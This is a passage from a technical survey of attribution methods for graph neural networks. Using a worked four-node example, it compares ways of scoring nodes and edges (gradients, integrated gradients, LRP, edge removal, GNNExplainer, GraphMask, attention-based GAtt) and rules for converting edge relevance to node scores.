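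Yuan and colleagues object that both methods assume a node's final numbers reflect the importance of that node's input, which "may not be true". The four-node example below shows how this assumption can fail.

### One number per node

Suppose a node U has two features with relevance +2 and −2, and a node V has two features with relevance +1 and 0. Common ways of reducing each pair to one number give:

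| Rule | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute values | 4 | 1 |
| Norm (square root of the sum of squares) | 2.83 | 1 |
| Squared norm | 8 | 1 |
| Largest absolute value | 2 | 1 |

The signed sum ranks V above U, and all the other rules rank U above V. The network used both of U's features, but their effects cancelled out, so U's signed score of 0 makes it look as if the network ignored the node. However, the signed sum is the only rule here that keeps completeness, the property that the scores add up to the prediction or to its difference from a baseline. The four feature scores sum to 1, and so do the signed node scores. The absolute sums add up to 5, which corresponds to nothing in the network's output.

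The choice often varies with the method. Baldassarre and Azizpour use the squared norm for gradients. Longa and colleagues mention the largest absolute value. Pope and colleagues set negative gradients to zero and take the norm of the rest, while Grad-CAM sums the signed terms and then sets negative totals to zero. Pope and colleagues' rule would give U a score of 2 if its feature scores were gradients, and Grad-CAM would give it 0 if they were Grad-CAM terms.

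For methods that measure contributions, such as integrated gradients and LRP, the signed sum is the natural choice. Reporting the absolute sum next to it takes little extra work and shows users where effects cancel. The signed sum is harder to justify for plain gradients. The gradients with respect to an atom's number of hydrogens and its electric charge have different units, so it means little if they cancel. The norm also mixes units, but it doesn't hide a sensitive node through cancellation.

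Baldassarre and Azizpour prefer not to combine the scores. They argue that a node's features often mean something individually, whereas averaging over a pixel's colour channels is reasonable because a pixel is the smallest thing in an image that people can interpret. In the infection task, one person can be both sick and immune, and a total near zero would hide both facts. This is a good argument for features that people chose, but it is weaker for Pope and colleagues' scene graphs, where each object has 2,048 features from an image network that nobody could interpret one by one.

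### Exact scores for a restricted network

Completeness holds for integrated gradients only if the integral is exact. In practice, programs approximate it with the gradients at a limited number of points on the path, so the scores miss the correct total by some amount. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, remove this error by changing the network. Their framework, APEX, uses a GNN called PolyGIN in which every operation is a polynomial. It replaces the ReLU with

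$$\sigma(z) = z + \theta z^2$$

where training sets $\theta$, and it replaces the usual normalization with multiplication by learned constants.

Each such activation at most doubles the degree of the polynomial. After $L$ activations, the output has degree at most $2^L$ in the input features, and its gradient has degree at most $2^L - 1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method for choosing points and weights, integrates any polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly with $m$ points, so $2^{L-1}$ points are enough to integrate the gradient exactly.

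The simplest case has one activation with $\theta = 1$ and one feature, so the output is $x + x^2$ and its derivative is $1 + 2x$. For a path from 0 to 1, the recipe needs a single point, the midpoint, where the derivative is 2. The score is therefore 2, exactly the difference between the outputs at 1 and 0. Gradient times input would use the derivative at the end of the path and give 3.

APEX then sums the signed scores of each node's features, so the node scores still add up to $f(X) - f(X')$. Feng and colleagues deliberately keep the signs. A positive total means the node supports the class relative to the baseline, and a negative total means it counts against the class. With four activations and eight points, the remaining error was about the size of ordinary rounding error.

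Despite the restriction, PolyGIN's accuracy was less than one percentage point below a standard network's on four of the five data sets and 0.7 points above it on the fifth. However, it sometimes trained for much longer (800 passes through the data instead of 100 for Mutagenicity). A larger drawback is that APEX can't explain a network already trained with ReLUs, batch normalization or attention. The guarantee also covers only the logit, because softmax is not a polynomial. The number of points doubles with each additional activation, so ten activations would require 512 points.

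The benefit is also limited, because ordinary integrated gradients approximates the same integral, and users can make its error small by adding points. Feng and colleagues report that APEX also explains predictions more faithfully than integrated gradients with 50 points, but some of this improvement could come from the different network. Even when the integral is exact, how informative it is depends on the baseline.

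### Where information starts and where it arrives

Each node in the four-node example has one feature, so there is nothing to add up within a row, and any differences come from the methods. The network passes P's feature of 1 through C to P, Q and R, and outputs 3.

| Method | P | C | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients from zero, LRP | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
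| Excitation backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CAM, or Grad-CAM on the last layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is 3 at every node because three two-step walks start at each one, so raising any node's feature by 1 would raise the output by 3. *BAGEL* notes that a linear function has the same gradient at every input, so even a graph with all features at 0 and an output of 0 would score (3, 3, 3, 3). SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation give the same scores here, because SmoothGrad averages identical gradients and there are no negative values for guided backpropagation to remove.

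Multiplying the gradient by the input leaves only P with a score. Integrated gradients gives the same result because the gradient doesn't change along the path. LRP first divides the output of 3 equally among P, Q and R in the last layer. Each of them received its 1 from C, so all three units of relevance go back to C. C received its value from P, so P ends up with all the relevance. Excitation backpropagation propagates probabilities along the same route.

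CAM instead reads off the numbers that the nodes hold at the end, which are 1, 0, 1 and 1. (The readout here is a sum and not an average, which only changes the scale.)

The scores (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 1) both add up to 3, and both correctly describe the same calculation. Input-level methods show which nodes the information started from, while methods that use a hidden layer show which nodes it had reached by that layer. A reader who takes the CAM scores to describe the input would conclude that Q's feature matters as much as P's, even though Q's feature is 0 and contributed nothing.

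C gets 0 in every row except the one for the gradient and its two variants, although every walk passes through it and the output would be 0 without it. C has nothing to send at the start and holds nothing at the end, so its contribution is visible only in between. Grad-CAM on the first layer gives C the whole score, (0, 1.5, 0, 0), and LRP assigns C the full relevance of 3 while propagating back to the input. For this sort of reason, Baldassarre and Azizpour propose combining the relevance from several message-passing steps. But a simple average over layers, in Pope and colleagues' version, gives (0.5, 0.75, 0.5, 0.5), which ranks C first and no longer distinguishes P, the only source of information, from Q and R.

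The example exaggerates C's disappearance in one respect, because it omits the self-loops that most graph convolutional networks, including Pope and colleagues', add. With self-loops and the same weights, the four-node network outputs 6 and its last layer holds (2, 2, 1, 1), so CAM gives C a high score. The input-level scores become (6, 0, 0, 0), so C's score there is still zero.

Recoding the features as +1 and −1 gives C a nonzero score from gradient times input. To keep the output at 3, the network needs a weight of 1.5 on each feature and a constant of 6, so the scores are (1.5, −1.5, −1.5, −1.5). But C's −1.5 reflects only that it lacks the feature that P has. Q and R also lack it and get the same score, although C relays the information and they only receive it. Integrated gradients still gives (3, 0, 0, 0) if the baseline changes to −1 along with the coding.

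## How an edge gets a relevance score

A feature-based method can score an edge's features, as LRP did in Baldassarre and Azizpour's infection task, but not the edge's presence. There are now several ways to score its presence, and they give different results for the same edge.

### Edges with and without features

Each edge in the infection task has one feature that marks whether it is virtual and one that is irrelevant. Baldassarre and Azizpour trained a network with a single message-passing step on 100,000 random graphs of up to 30 people, then explained its predictions for individual people. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP all found the people and edges that mattered, though in one example guided backpropagation gave the edge very little relevance.

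In another case, a healthy person has a sick contact but stays healthy because their connection is virtual. LRP gave positive relevance to the contact's sickness, and the edge's negative relevance counteracted it. Without the edge's score, a reader would not learn that the type of connection prevented the infection.

Their other task was to predict how well organic molecules dissolve in water, using about 1,000 molecules. Each bond's features were its type, whether it was conjugated and whether it belonged to a ring. LRP gave positive relevance to OH groups and negative relevance to non-polar aromatic rings, as a chemist would expect. When they altered one molecule by hand, turning single carbon–oxygen bonds into double bonds and removing oxygen atoms that LRP had marked as important, the predicted solubility fell. This result is encouraging but comes from only one molecule.

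The edges had features in both tasks, so neither experiment tests the paper's claim that these methods overlook edges without features. Only an argument supports the claim, and it is sound for methods that score only features. The proposed remedy, combining the relevance from several message-passing steps, is also untested. In the four-node example, it would let a reader work out that the information went from P to C and then outwards.

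This works because the example has so few edges. If relevance moves from two nodes to two others and all four possible edges exist, the node totals do not determine how much each edge carried.

### Relevance carried along an edge

LRP already calculates the missing amounts on its way back through the network, so a program only has to store them. Schwarzenberg, Hübner and colleagues (2019), in *Layerwise Relevance Visualization in Convolutional Text Graph Classifiers*, did this for a graph convolutional network. They treat the rescaled adjacency matrix $\tilde A$ as the weights of an ordinary layer. If node $j$ has relevance $R_j$ after a message-passing step, the edge from $i$ to $j$ carries back

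$$e_{ij} = \frac{\tilde A_{ij}\, h_i}{\sum_k \tilde A_{kj}\, h_k}\, R_j$$

where $h_i$ is the number that node $i$ sends. With several numbers per node, the edge's relevance is the sum over all of them. An edge gets one such amount per step, and adding these gives its total.

In the four-node example, P, Q and R each pass 1 unit of relevance back to C through the second step. C then passes all 3 units back to P through the first step. The edge C–P therefore carries 1 + 3 = 4 units, and C–Q and C–R carry 1 each.

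These amounts measure the relevance that flows through each edge and are not subtracted from the nodes' relevance. The input nodes still receive the full relevance of 3, so adding the edge scores to the node scores would count the same relevance more than once.

With self-loops and the same weights, the four-node network outputs 6, and the two steps together carry 12 units of relevance. C–P carries 6 of them, C–Q and C–R carry 1 each, and the self-loops carry the other 4. A drawing of the original graph has no self-loops, so it can't show that third of the relevance.

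Schwarzenberg and colleagues tested the method on a network that sorts sentences from medical abstracts into types such as "method" and "result". The nodes are words and the edges are grammatical dependencies. They discarded the type of each dependency, so the edges had no features. The classifier's performance fell much faster when they deleted the most relevant edges first than when they deleted the least relevant first. The scores are therefore informative, but comparing an ordering only with its reverse is a weak test.

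### Treating the connection as an input

A more general approach treats each entry of the adjacency matrix as an input and applies the usual methods to it. The gradient $\partial f/\partial A_{ij}$ measures how fast the output changes as the edge's weight increases slightly. Gradient times weight multiplies this gradient by $A_{ij}$, which makes no difference for existing edges in an unweighted graph because they all have weight 1.

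Removal, also called occlusion, runs the network again without the edge:

$$r_{ij} = f(A) - f(A \text{ without } ij)$$

Integrated gradients starts from a graph with no edges, strengthens all of them together until they reach their real weights, and averages the gradient on the way:

$$r_{ij} = A_{ij} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\tau A)}{\partial A_{ij}}\, d\tau$$

The output of the four-node example, with $a$, $b$ and $c$ as the weights of C–P, C–Q and C–R and P's feature at 1, is $a^2 + ab + ac$. The methods give:

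| Method | C–P | C–Q | C–R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times weight | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| LRP, both steps added | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Removal | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

The gradient for $a$ is $2a + b + c = 4$, and the gradients for $b$ and $c$ both equal $a = 1$. The three gradients sum to 6, twice the output, because every walk takes two steps along edges and is counted in full for each step.

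Removing C–P leaves P with no neighbours, so the output falls from 3 to 0. Removing C–Q breaks only the walk P–C–Q, so the output falls from 3 to 2.

For integrated gradients, all the weights equal $\tau$ on the path, so the gradients are $4\tau$, $\tau$ and $\tau$, with averages of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. An edge's Shapley value is the average increase it brings when the edges are added in every possible order. The walk P–C–P needs only the edge C–P, so that edge gets the walk's full value of 1. Each of the other walks needs two edges, and each edge gets half of the walk's value.

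All five methods rank the edges in the same order, so any of them can be used to find the most important edge. The sizes of the scores mean different things, though. A chemist who wants to know what would happen without a bond needs the removal score. Someone who wants to divide the output of 3 among the edges needs integrated gradients or Shapley values.

C–P gets 4 from the gradient and 3 from removal because the network uses it in both message-passing steps. If each edge had a separate weight for each step, the output would be $a_1(a_2 + b_2 + c_2)$, which is linear in each weight. Gradients and removal would then agree, giving C–P, C–Q and C–R scores of 3, 0 and 0 in the first step and 1, 1 and 1 in the second. He, Rafiey and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree in this way for linear GNNs, and that the scores within each step add up to the output. They also found that the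 gradient and removal scores for each step were very similar in trained networks with ReLUs.

The adjacency matrix has two entries for an undirected edge, one per direction. In the example, the gradient is 3 for the entry that carries messages from P to C and 1 for the entry that carries messages from C to P. Removing each entry separately gives the same two values, which total 4, but removing both at once gives 3. Programs differ in whether they remove one entry at a time or both together. The StellarGraph software demonstration *Interpreting nodes and edges with saliency maps in GCN* sets one entry at a time to zero.

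The demonstration uses integrated gradients, with 50 points on the path, to explain the predicted subject of one paper in Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers. It shows drawings of the results from integrated gradients and edge removal side by side and describes them as quite consistent. This is weak evidence because the demonstration reports no measure of agreement. The practical argument for integrated gradients is stronger, because the method needs a fixed number of backward passes, while removal needs a new run of the network for every edge.

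Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki (2021), in *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks by Extending Explainability Methods*, measured the cost of removal. On average it took 3.6 seconds on Cora but 705 seconds on a graph of products that people buy together. Their faster alternative adapts LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input. It works as follows:

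1. Make many copies of the graph, and in each copy multiply the messages on some randomly chosen edges by a weight between 0 and 1.
2. Run the network on every copy.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from the edge weights, counting copies close to the original graph more heavily and penalizing large coefficients.
4. Use each edge's coefficient as its score.

This took 1.0 and 79 seconds on the same two graphs. A simplified version switches edges fully on or off, counts all eight possible graphs equally and has no penalty. On the four-node example, it gives the edges scores of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, the same as their Shapley values.

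### Half-present, removed and absent edges

Integrated gradients and the LIME variant both run the network on edges that are partly present. When all three edges of the four-node example have weight 0.5, the output is 0.75, a quarter of the original rather than half, because every message passes through two weakened edges. This is harmless in a linear network, where the formula is known. But training uses only weights of 0 and 1, so it does not control a trained network's output for weights in between. Two networks could therefore give the same output on every real graph and still get different relevance scores.

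Removing an edge avoids partial edges but can also create unfamiliar inputs. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, point out that a network trained on graphs in which every node has many neighbours may become unstable when some nodes have few. An edge may then appear important only because removing it changes the number of neighbours. Their method, GraphMask, replaces the edge's message with a learned constant, so the node still has the same number of inputs.

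They also warn that integrated gradients systematically underrates information that travels a long way, because edges in later layers, while only partly present, weaken the gradients that reach earlier layers. In a linear network, integrated gradients gives each edge $1/k$ of a contribution that crosses $k$ different edges. A single edge on a long path therefore scores low, but the scores along the path still add up to the whole contribution. In a network with ReLUs, this is not guaranteed for each path.

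The evidence comes from a network with three message-passing layers that answers questions by combining information from several documents. Integrated gradients gave only 11.3% of its total score to edges in the first layer, but removing all edges in that layer lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the last layer. The gap is large enough to matter, although removing a whole layer of messages is a drastic change that the network was not trained to handle.

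Another difficulty is that integrated gradients always gives missing edges a score of 0, because their weight is 0 at the start and end of the path. In StellarGraph's demonstration, only 210 of the matrix's more than seven million entries have a nonzero score. The plain gradient can be nonzero for a missing edge. In the four-node example, it is 1 for the missing edge P–Q, the same as for the existing edge C–Q. Adding P–Q would raise the output by 2, from 3 to 5, because it creates the walks P–Q–P and P–Q–C.

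Whether absent edges belong in an explanation depends on the task. A molecule may be safe because it lacks a certain bond, and a program may be vulnerable because no path leads through a length check. The question-answering network is unusual because its designers added a special edge type between any two mentions that no other edge joined. GraphMask kept these edges only in the first layer, and they made up 31.9% of all the edges it kept. In a graph without such edges, an explanation method would have no entry to score for the same information.

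Gradients can also miss the effect of existing edges. Suppose a node adds messages of 1 and −2 and applies a ReLU. Its output is 0, and both edges have a gradient of 0. Removing the edge carrying −2 would raise the output to 1, so removal shows that this edge was suppressing the other.

### Learned edge masks

GNNExplainer searches for a whole set of edges at once. It gives every edge a mask value $\omega$ between 0 and 1, multiplies the messages by these values, and adjusts them by gradient descent to minimize

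$$\text{CE}\big(Y, f(\Omega)\big) + \alpha \|\Omega\|_1 + \beta H(\Omega)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the masked graph still gives the original prediction $Y$. The second term penalizes the sum of the mask values, and the third penalizes values near one half. The final mask values are the edge scores.

He, Rafiey and colleagues show that, for a classifier with two classes, the first term makes 1 the best mask value for an edge if strengthening that edge always raises the score of the predicted class, whatever the edge's current weight, and 0 if strengthening it always lowers the score. The mask depends on the sign of the gradient, not its size. If the output of the four-node network is the score for one of two classes and the penalties are small, all three edges end up at 1, although C–P has four times the gradient of the others.

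A mask value of 0 is also ambiguous, because irrelevant edges and edges that count against the prediction can both get it. To check this, He, Rafiey and colleagues trained a one-layer network to predict whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. They compared GNNExplainer's masks with those from a rule that gives 1 to every edge with a gradient above a small threshold and 0 to the rest. The average cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for masks that point in the same direction, was 0.998. Running GNNExplainer a second time for the opposite class recovers the edges that count against the prediction. Subtracting the second mask from the first gave a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients.

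The match is looser in larger networks. For a four-layer network that predicts how far a node is from the nearest infected node, the similarity to the simple rule was 0.85. When each edge's weight was reduced from 1 to 0 in trained networks, few gradients changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification, so the theorem's condition rarely holds there. This matters for molecules and many code graphs, where the network usually makes one prediction for the whole graph. The theory also considers one edge at a time, while GNNExplainer adjusts all edges together.

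Schlichtkrull and colleagues criticize GNNExplainer for a different reason. Their test graphs have a centre node with 6 to 12 outer nodes and coloured edges, and a network has to decide whether one colour is more common than another. The network must count all edges of both colours, so a faithful explanation should include all of them. The results were:

| Method | Share of chosen edges that were correct | Share of correct edges that it found |
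|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 100% | 16.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| GraphMask, fitted to each graph separately | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| GraphMask, trained on many graphs | 98.8% | 100% |

If a graph has more red edges than blue ones, the network gives the same prediction for a graph with a single red edge, and GNNExplainer found that shortcut. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias. The single edge is enough for the prediction but does not describe what the network counted, so users of GNNExplainer need to know which of the two they are asking about.

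GraphMask avoids the shortcut by learning one rule for all graphs. For every edge in every layer, a small network takes the message and the numbers at the edge's two ends and outputs whether to keep the message. The final prediction is not one of its inputs, so it has no information about which colour won. PGExplainer (2020) also trains a small network on many examples to predict the mask values, but its objective is like GNNExplainer's. Explaining a new graph then takes only one run of the trained network, though the mask can only be as good as a rule that fits all the training examples.

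### Attention weights

Some GNNs calculate a weight for each incoming message and average the messages using these weights. In a graph attention network (GAT), each attention weight depends on the nodes that send and receive the message, and the weights of all messages arriving at a node sum to 1. These weights look like edge scores that the model has already computed, and researchers who use them as a baseline usually average them over the layers.

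*Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows why averaging an edge's weights across layers misleads. In one example, an edge leading to the node of interest has a weight of 0.9 in the first of two layers and 0.25 in the second, so the average is 0.575. But the message from the first layer has to pass through the node's self-loop in the second layer, which also has a weight of 0.25, so only 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 of it arrives. Adding the edge's second-layer weight of 0.25 gives a corrected score of 0.475.

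Their method, GAtt, does this for every route from an edge to the node of interest. For a network with $L$ layers, the score of the edge from $i$ to $j$ for a prediction at node $v$ is

$$\phi_{ij}^v = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A(L)\cdots A(m+1)\big]_{v,j}\,\big[A(m)\big]_{j,i}$$

where $A(m)$ is the table of attention weights in layer $m$. The product in the first bracket is the share of a message at $j$ that still reaches $v$ in the remaining layers. For the last layer nothing remains, so the bracket is 1 if $j$ is $v$ and 0 otherwise. This also fixes a cruder error of the average, which gives an edge credit for its weight in the last layer even if that edge leads to some other node.

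Shin and colleagues tested the scores on seven data sets by setting an edge's attention coefficient to zero before the weights are normalized, which weakens the edge without deleting it, and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. For GATs, GAtt scores correlated with this fall at 0.69 to 0.88, compared with 0.05 to 0.37 for averaged attention. For GATv2, a later variant, GAtt's correlation was only 0.03 to 0.27. That was still mostly better than averaging, but on this evidence it is hard to call attention a faithful explanation of GATv2.

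Attention weights also don't directly reflect what a message contains. Suppose the four-node network used attention, C gave equal weight to its three neighbours, and the prediction was the final number at Q. GAtt would give the edges from P, Q and R to C a score of 1/3 each, even though only P sends a nonzero message. Multiplying each route by the number it carries would correct this, but the result would be closer to gradient times input than to attention.

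Some models use gates, which scale each message separately and need not sum to 1. Schlichtkrull and colleagues studied one such model for semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence. Its gates averaged 0.16. Dropping the messages with unusually low gates removed 42% of the edges and lowered the model's F1 score by 16.1%. GraphMask could replace at least 84% of the messages in the same kind of model while lowering F1 by less than 1%. A low gate evidently did not mean that the model could do without the message.

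### Adding the scores of the two end nodes

The last approach builds edge scores out of node scores. Kasanishi and colleagues reason that an edge is a path for the information at its two ends, so its importance is the sum of the importance of the two messages that pass along it. For a step $t$, their version of Grad-CAM gives the edge between $v$ and $w$ the score

$$L[t,v,w] = \alpha^t \cdot W h_v^{t-1} + \alpha^t \cdot W h_w^{t-1}$$

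where $W h_v^{t-1}$ is the message that $v$ sends and $\alpha^t$ holds the gradients with respect to the messages, averaged over all nodes. Their gradient version adds up the gradients with respect to the two messages instead.

In the four-node example, the gradient version gives every edge the same score within each step. In the first step, every node's message has a gradient of 3, so every edge scores 6. In the second step, C's message has a gradient of 3 and the others have 1, so every edge scores 4. The Grad-CAM version gives C–P, C–Q and C–R scores of 3, 0 and 0 in the first step and 1.5 each in the second.

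The sums can still work well when the important nodes lie next to each other. Kasanishi and colleagues ran two tests with known answers. In one, the right edges form a house-shaped pattern attached to a random graph. In the other, they form the benzene ring in a molecule. The scores are the share of the right edges among the top five or six:

| Method | House pattern | Benzene ring |
|---|---|---|
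| Gradients of the two ends | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Grad-CAM of the two ends | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| LIME variant | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Removal | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| GNNExplainer, as they reran it | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Random order | 0.15 | 0.36 |

No method was best in both tests, and Grad-CAM ranked almost last in one and near the top in the other. Summing node scores suits a benzene ring, because if all six atoms score highly, so do the six bonds between them. The sum would fail if an unimportant bond joined two important atoms, because that bond would score higher than any other in the molecule.

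A further problem appears if someone converts these edge scores back to node scores. Take the Grad-CAM scores from the first step of the four-node example. The node scores are 3 for P and 0 for the others, which gives edge scores of (3, 0, 0). Giving half of each edge's score to each of its ends produces 1.5 for P and 1.5 for C. Half of P's score has moved to C, although the calculation has used nothing about C except that it is P's neighbour. In general, if node $v$ has score $s_v$ and $d_v$ neighbours, the round trip turns its score into

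$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_v s_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} s_u\Big)$$

This smooths the original scores across the graph and favours nodes with many neighbours. It adds no information about edges, so the original scores are the better choice when the goal is node scores.

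## Rules for moving edge relevance to nodes

GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and many other explanation methods score edges. *Dual Explanations via Subgraph Matching for Malware Detection* (2025) attributes this to the fact that GNNs pass messages only along edges. A study that uses these methods to rank nodes needs a conversion rule, a formula that turns the relevance of a node's edges into one score for the node. Researchers have used several such rules, and the choice can affect which node ranks first.

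### Eight rules

In the formulas below, $r_e$ is the relevance of edge $e$ and $d_v$ is the number of edges at node $v$. The sums, products and maximum run over the edges at $v$. Two of the rules need a separate relevance for each direction of an edge, so $r_{v \to u}$ is the relevance of the messages from $v$ to $u$.

| Rule | Score of node $v$ | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $\frac{1}{2}\sum_e r_e$ | Both ends of an edge are equally responsible for its effect |
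| Plain sum | $\sum_e r_e$ | Each end deserves credit for the whole edge |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{d_v}\sum_e r_e$ | A node is as important as its average edge |
| Maximum | $\max_e r_e$ | One important edge makes a node important |
| Geometric mean | $\big(\prod_e r_e\big)^{1/d_v}$ | A node's edges work together, so a weak one weakens the node |
| Harmonic mean | $d_v \big/ \sum_e \frac{1}{r_e}$ | A node is important only if all its edges are |
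| All to the sender | $\sum_u r_{v \to u}$ | An edge matters because of the information it carries |
| All to the receiver | $\sum_u r_{u \to v}$ | An edge matters because of what it changes where it arrives |

In the four-node example, integrated gradients gave the edge C–P a relevance of 2 and the edges C–Q and C–R 0.5 each. The rules turn these numbers into the following node scores:

| Rule | P | C | Q | R |
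|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plain sum | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean | 2 | 0.79 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All to the sender | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All to the receiver | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The sender and receiver rules require each direction of an edge to be a separate input. Integrated gradients then gives 1.5 to the direction from P to C and 0.5 to each of the three directions leading out of C. The directions from Q and R to C get 0, because Q and R have nothing to send. Averaging the sender and receiver scores gives the same result as the equal split. This holds in any graph, since the two rules together give every edge's relevance once to each end.

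C ranks first under the equal split, the plain sum and the receiver rule. P ranks first under all three means, and the two tie under the maximum and the sender rule. All of these rankings use the same edge relevances.

### Why the top node changes

P, Q and R have one edge each, so the plain sum, the maximum and the three means all give each of these nodes its edge's relevance. These five rules differ only in C's score, which ranges from 0.67 to 3.

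Sums favour nodes with many edges. Suppose the example had ten outer nodes instead of three, with P still the only one whose feature is 1. Integrated gradients would give C–P a relevance of 5.5 and each of the other nine edges 0.5. The equal split would then score C at 5 and P at 2.75, while the mean would score C at 1 and P at 5.5. C's mean stays at 1 however many outer nodes there are, even though every walk passes through C and the number of walks grows with each added node.

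Averaging edge relevance, with either the arithmetic or the harmonic mean, lowers a node's score when it has many unimportant edges. This matters in code graphs, where a statement can have edges for syntax, control flow and data flow. Suppose a call to memcpy has one data flow edge with relevance 0.9 and five syntax edges with relevance 0.1. Its arithmetic mean is 0.23 and its harmonic mean is 0.12, so a variable name with a single edge of relevance 0.3 would rank above it under both rules. The call would score 0.9 under the maximum and 0.7 under the equal split.

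Which of these behaviours is better depends on what the edge scores measure. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the network's output among the edges, so their scores can be added, and a node with many relevant edges does contribute to more of the output. In GNNExplainer, by contrast, a mask value of 0.9 means roughly that the edge should stay in the explanation, and a total of 1.8 for two such edges has no meaning on that scale.

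The original four-node example shows the problem with GNNExplainer. If its penalties are small, all three edges have a mask value of 1. The plain sum then gives C a score of 3 and the other nodes a score of 1, which is just the number of edges at each node. The maximum and all three means give every node a score of 1. Neither result adds information to a drawing of the graph, although the sum appears to.

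When edge scores are amounts, the equal split or the plain sum seems the natural choice. Both always rank the nodes in the same order, but only the equal split preserves the total, which is one of several requirements that can justify it. When the scores are mask values, the maximum is easier to defend, but the two ends of the highest-scored edge always tie for first place, so the maximum cannot show which of them matters more.

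### Zeros, negative scores and missing edges

The means also fail on some quite ordinary inputs. The table shows the score of a node with three edges of relevance 3, 0 and 0, of two nodes with two edges each, and of a node with no edges:

| Rule | 3, 0, 0 | 2, −2 | −2, −2 | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1.5 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Plain sum | 3 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 0 | −2 | undefined |
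| Maximum | 3 | 2 | −2 | undefined |
| Geometric mean | 0 | undefined | 2 | undefined |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | undefined | −2 | undefined |

The scores 3, 0 and 0 are those of C's edges in the first message-passing step of the four-node example. C receives the only message that carries anything in that step, yet its geometric and harmonic means are both 0. The harmonic mean's formula divides by 0 here, so the value 0 is its limit as the two smaller relevances approach 0. Adding a tiny constant to every edge's relevance would avoid the division by zero, but C's harmonic mean would then be about one and a half times that constant, whatever the relevance of C–P.

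Mask values rarely equal 0 exactly, because GNNExplainer passes them through a function that keeps them strictly between 0 and 1. Values close to 0 have nearly the same effect. For edge values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the mean is 0.60, the geometric mean is 0.20 and the harmonic mean is 0.03. The penalty on large masks pushes many values towards 0, so a node with many edges will usually have at least one near 0. The harmonic mean of its edge values is at most $d_v$ times the smallest value.

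Negative relevance causes other problems. With edges of 2 and −2, the harmonic mean divides by zero again, and small changes near this point swing it from −76 (for 2 and −1.9) to 84 (for 2 and −2.1). The geometric mean of 2 and −2 would be the square root of a negative number. Two edges of −2 have a geometric mean of +2, so a node that counts against the prediction would appear to support it. The equal split, the plain sum and the mean all return a number, but they can give a score of 0 to a node with two strong edges that cancel. When one edge is positive and the other negative, the maximum ignores the negative one.

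One option is to remove the negative scores first. *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification* (2020) sets negative edge gradients to 0 and divides the rest by the largest. All scores then lie between 0 and 1, but edges that count against the prediction can't be distinguished from irrelevant ones. The zeros also work poorly with a harmonic mean, which is 0 for any node that has an edge with a score of 0. Rescaling the edge scores so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1 causes the same problem for both nodes of the lowest-scoring edge.

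A node without edges has no edge relevance to convert, so a program will normally give it a score of 0. That is reasonable as a measure of its edges' relevance, but not of the node's. In Baldassarre and Azizpour's infection task, a sick person with no contacts remains sick because of their own features. A rule that uses only edge relevance cannot account for those features, so their relevance has to be included separately.

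### Self-loops and directions

Both ends of a self-loop are the same node, so under the equal split that node should get all of the loop's relevance. A program that visits each node once and adds half the relevance of each of its edges would give the node only half of it, and a program that discards self-loops before converting edge relevance to node scores would give it none.

This can change the result. In the version of the four-node example with self-loops, layer-wise relevance propagation gives C–P 6 units of relevance, C–Q and C–R 1 each, P's self-loop 3 and C's 1. The equal split then gives:

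| Treatment of self-loops | P | C | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The node gets both halves | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The node gets one half | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The program discards them | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

P comes first, ties with C or comes second, depending on a detail that a paper could easily leave out.

Self-loops also affect the explanation methods. Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* that many methods failed to identify important neighbours in GNNs without self-loops. A conversion rule that works well on one kind of network might therefore do badly on the other for reasons unrelated to the rule.

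The scores in the main table above come from adding the relevances of an undirected edge's two directions before converting them to node scores. If the program instead treats the directions as separate edges, C has six edges, and two have a relevance of 0 because Q and R send nothing. The harmonic means become 0.75 for P and 0 for C, Q and R. The equal split gives the same scores either way because it only adds.

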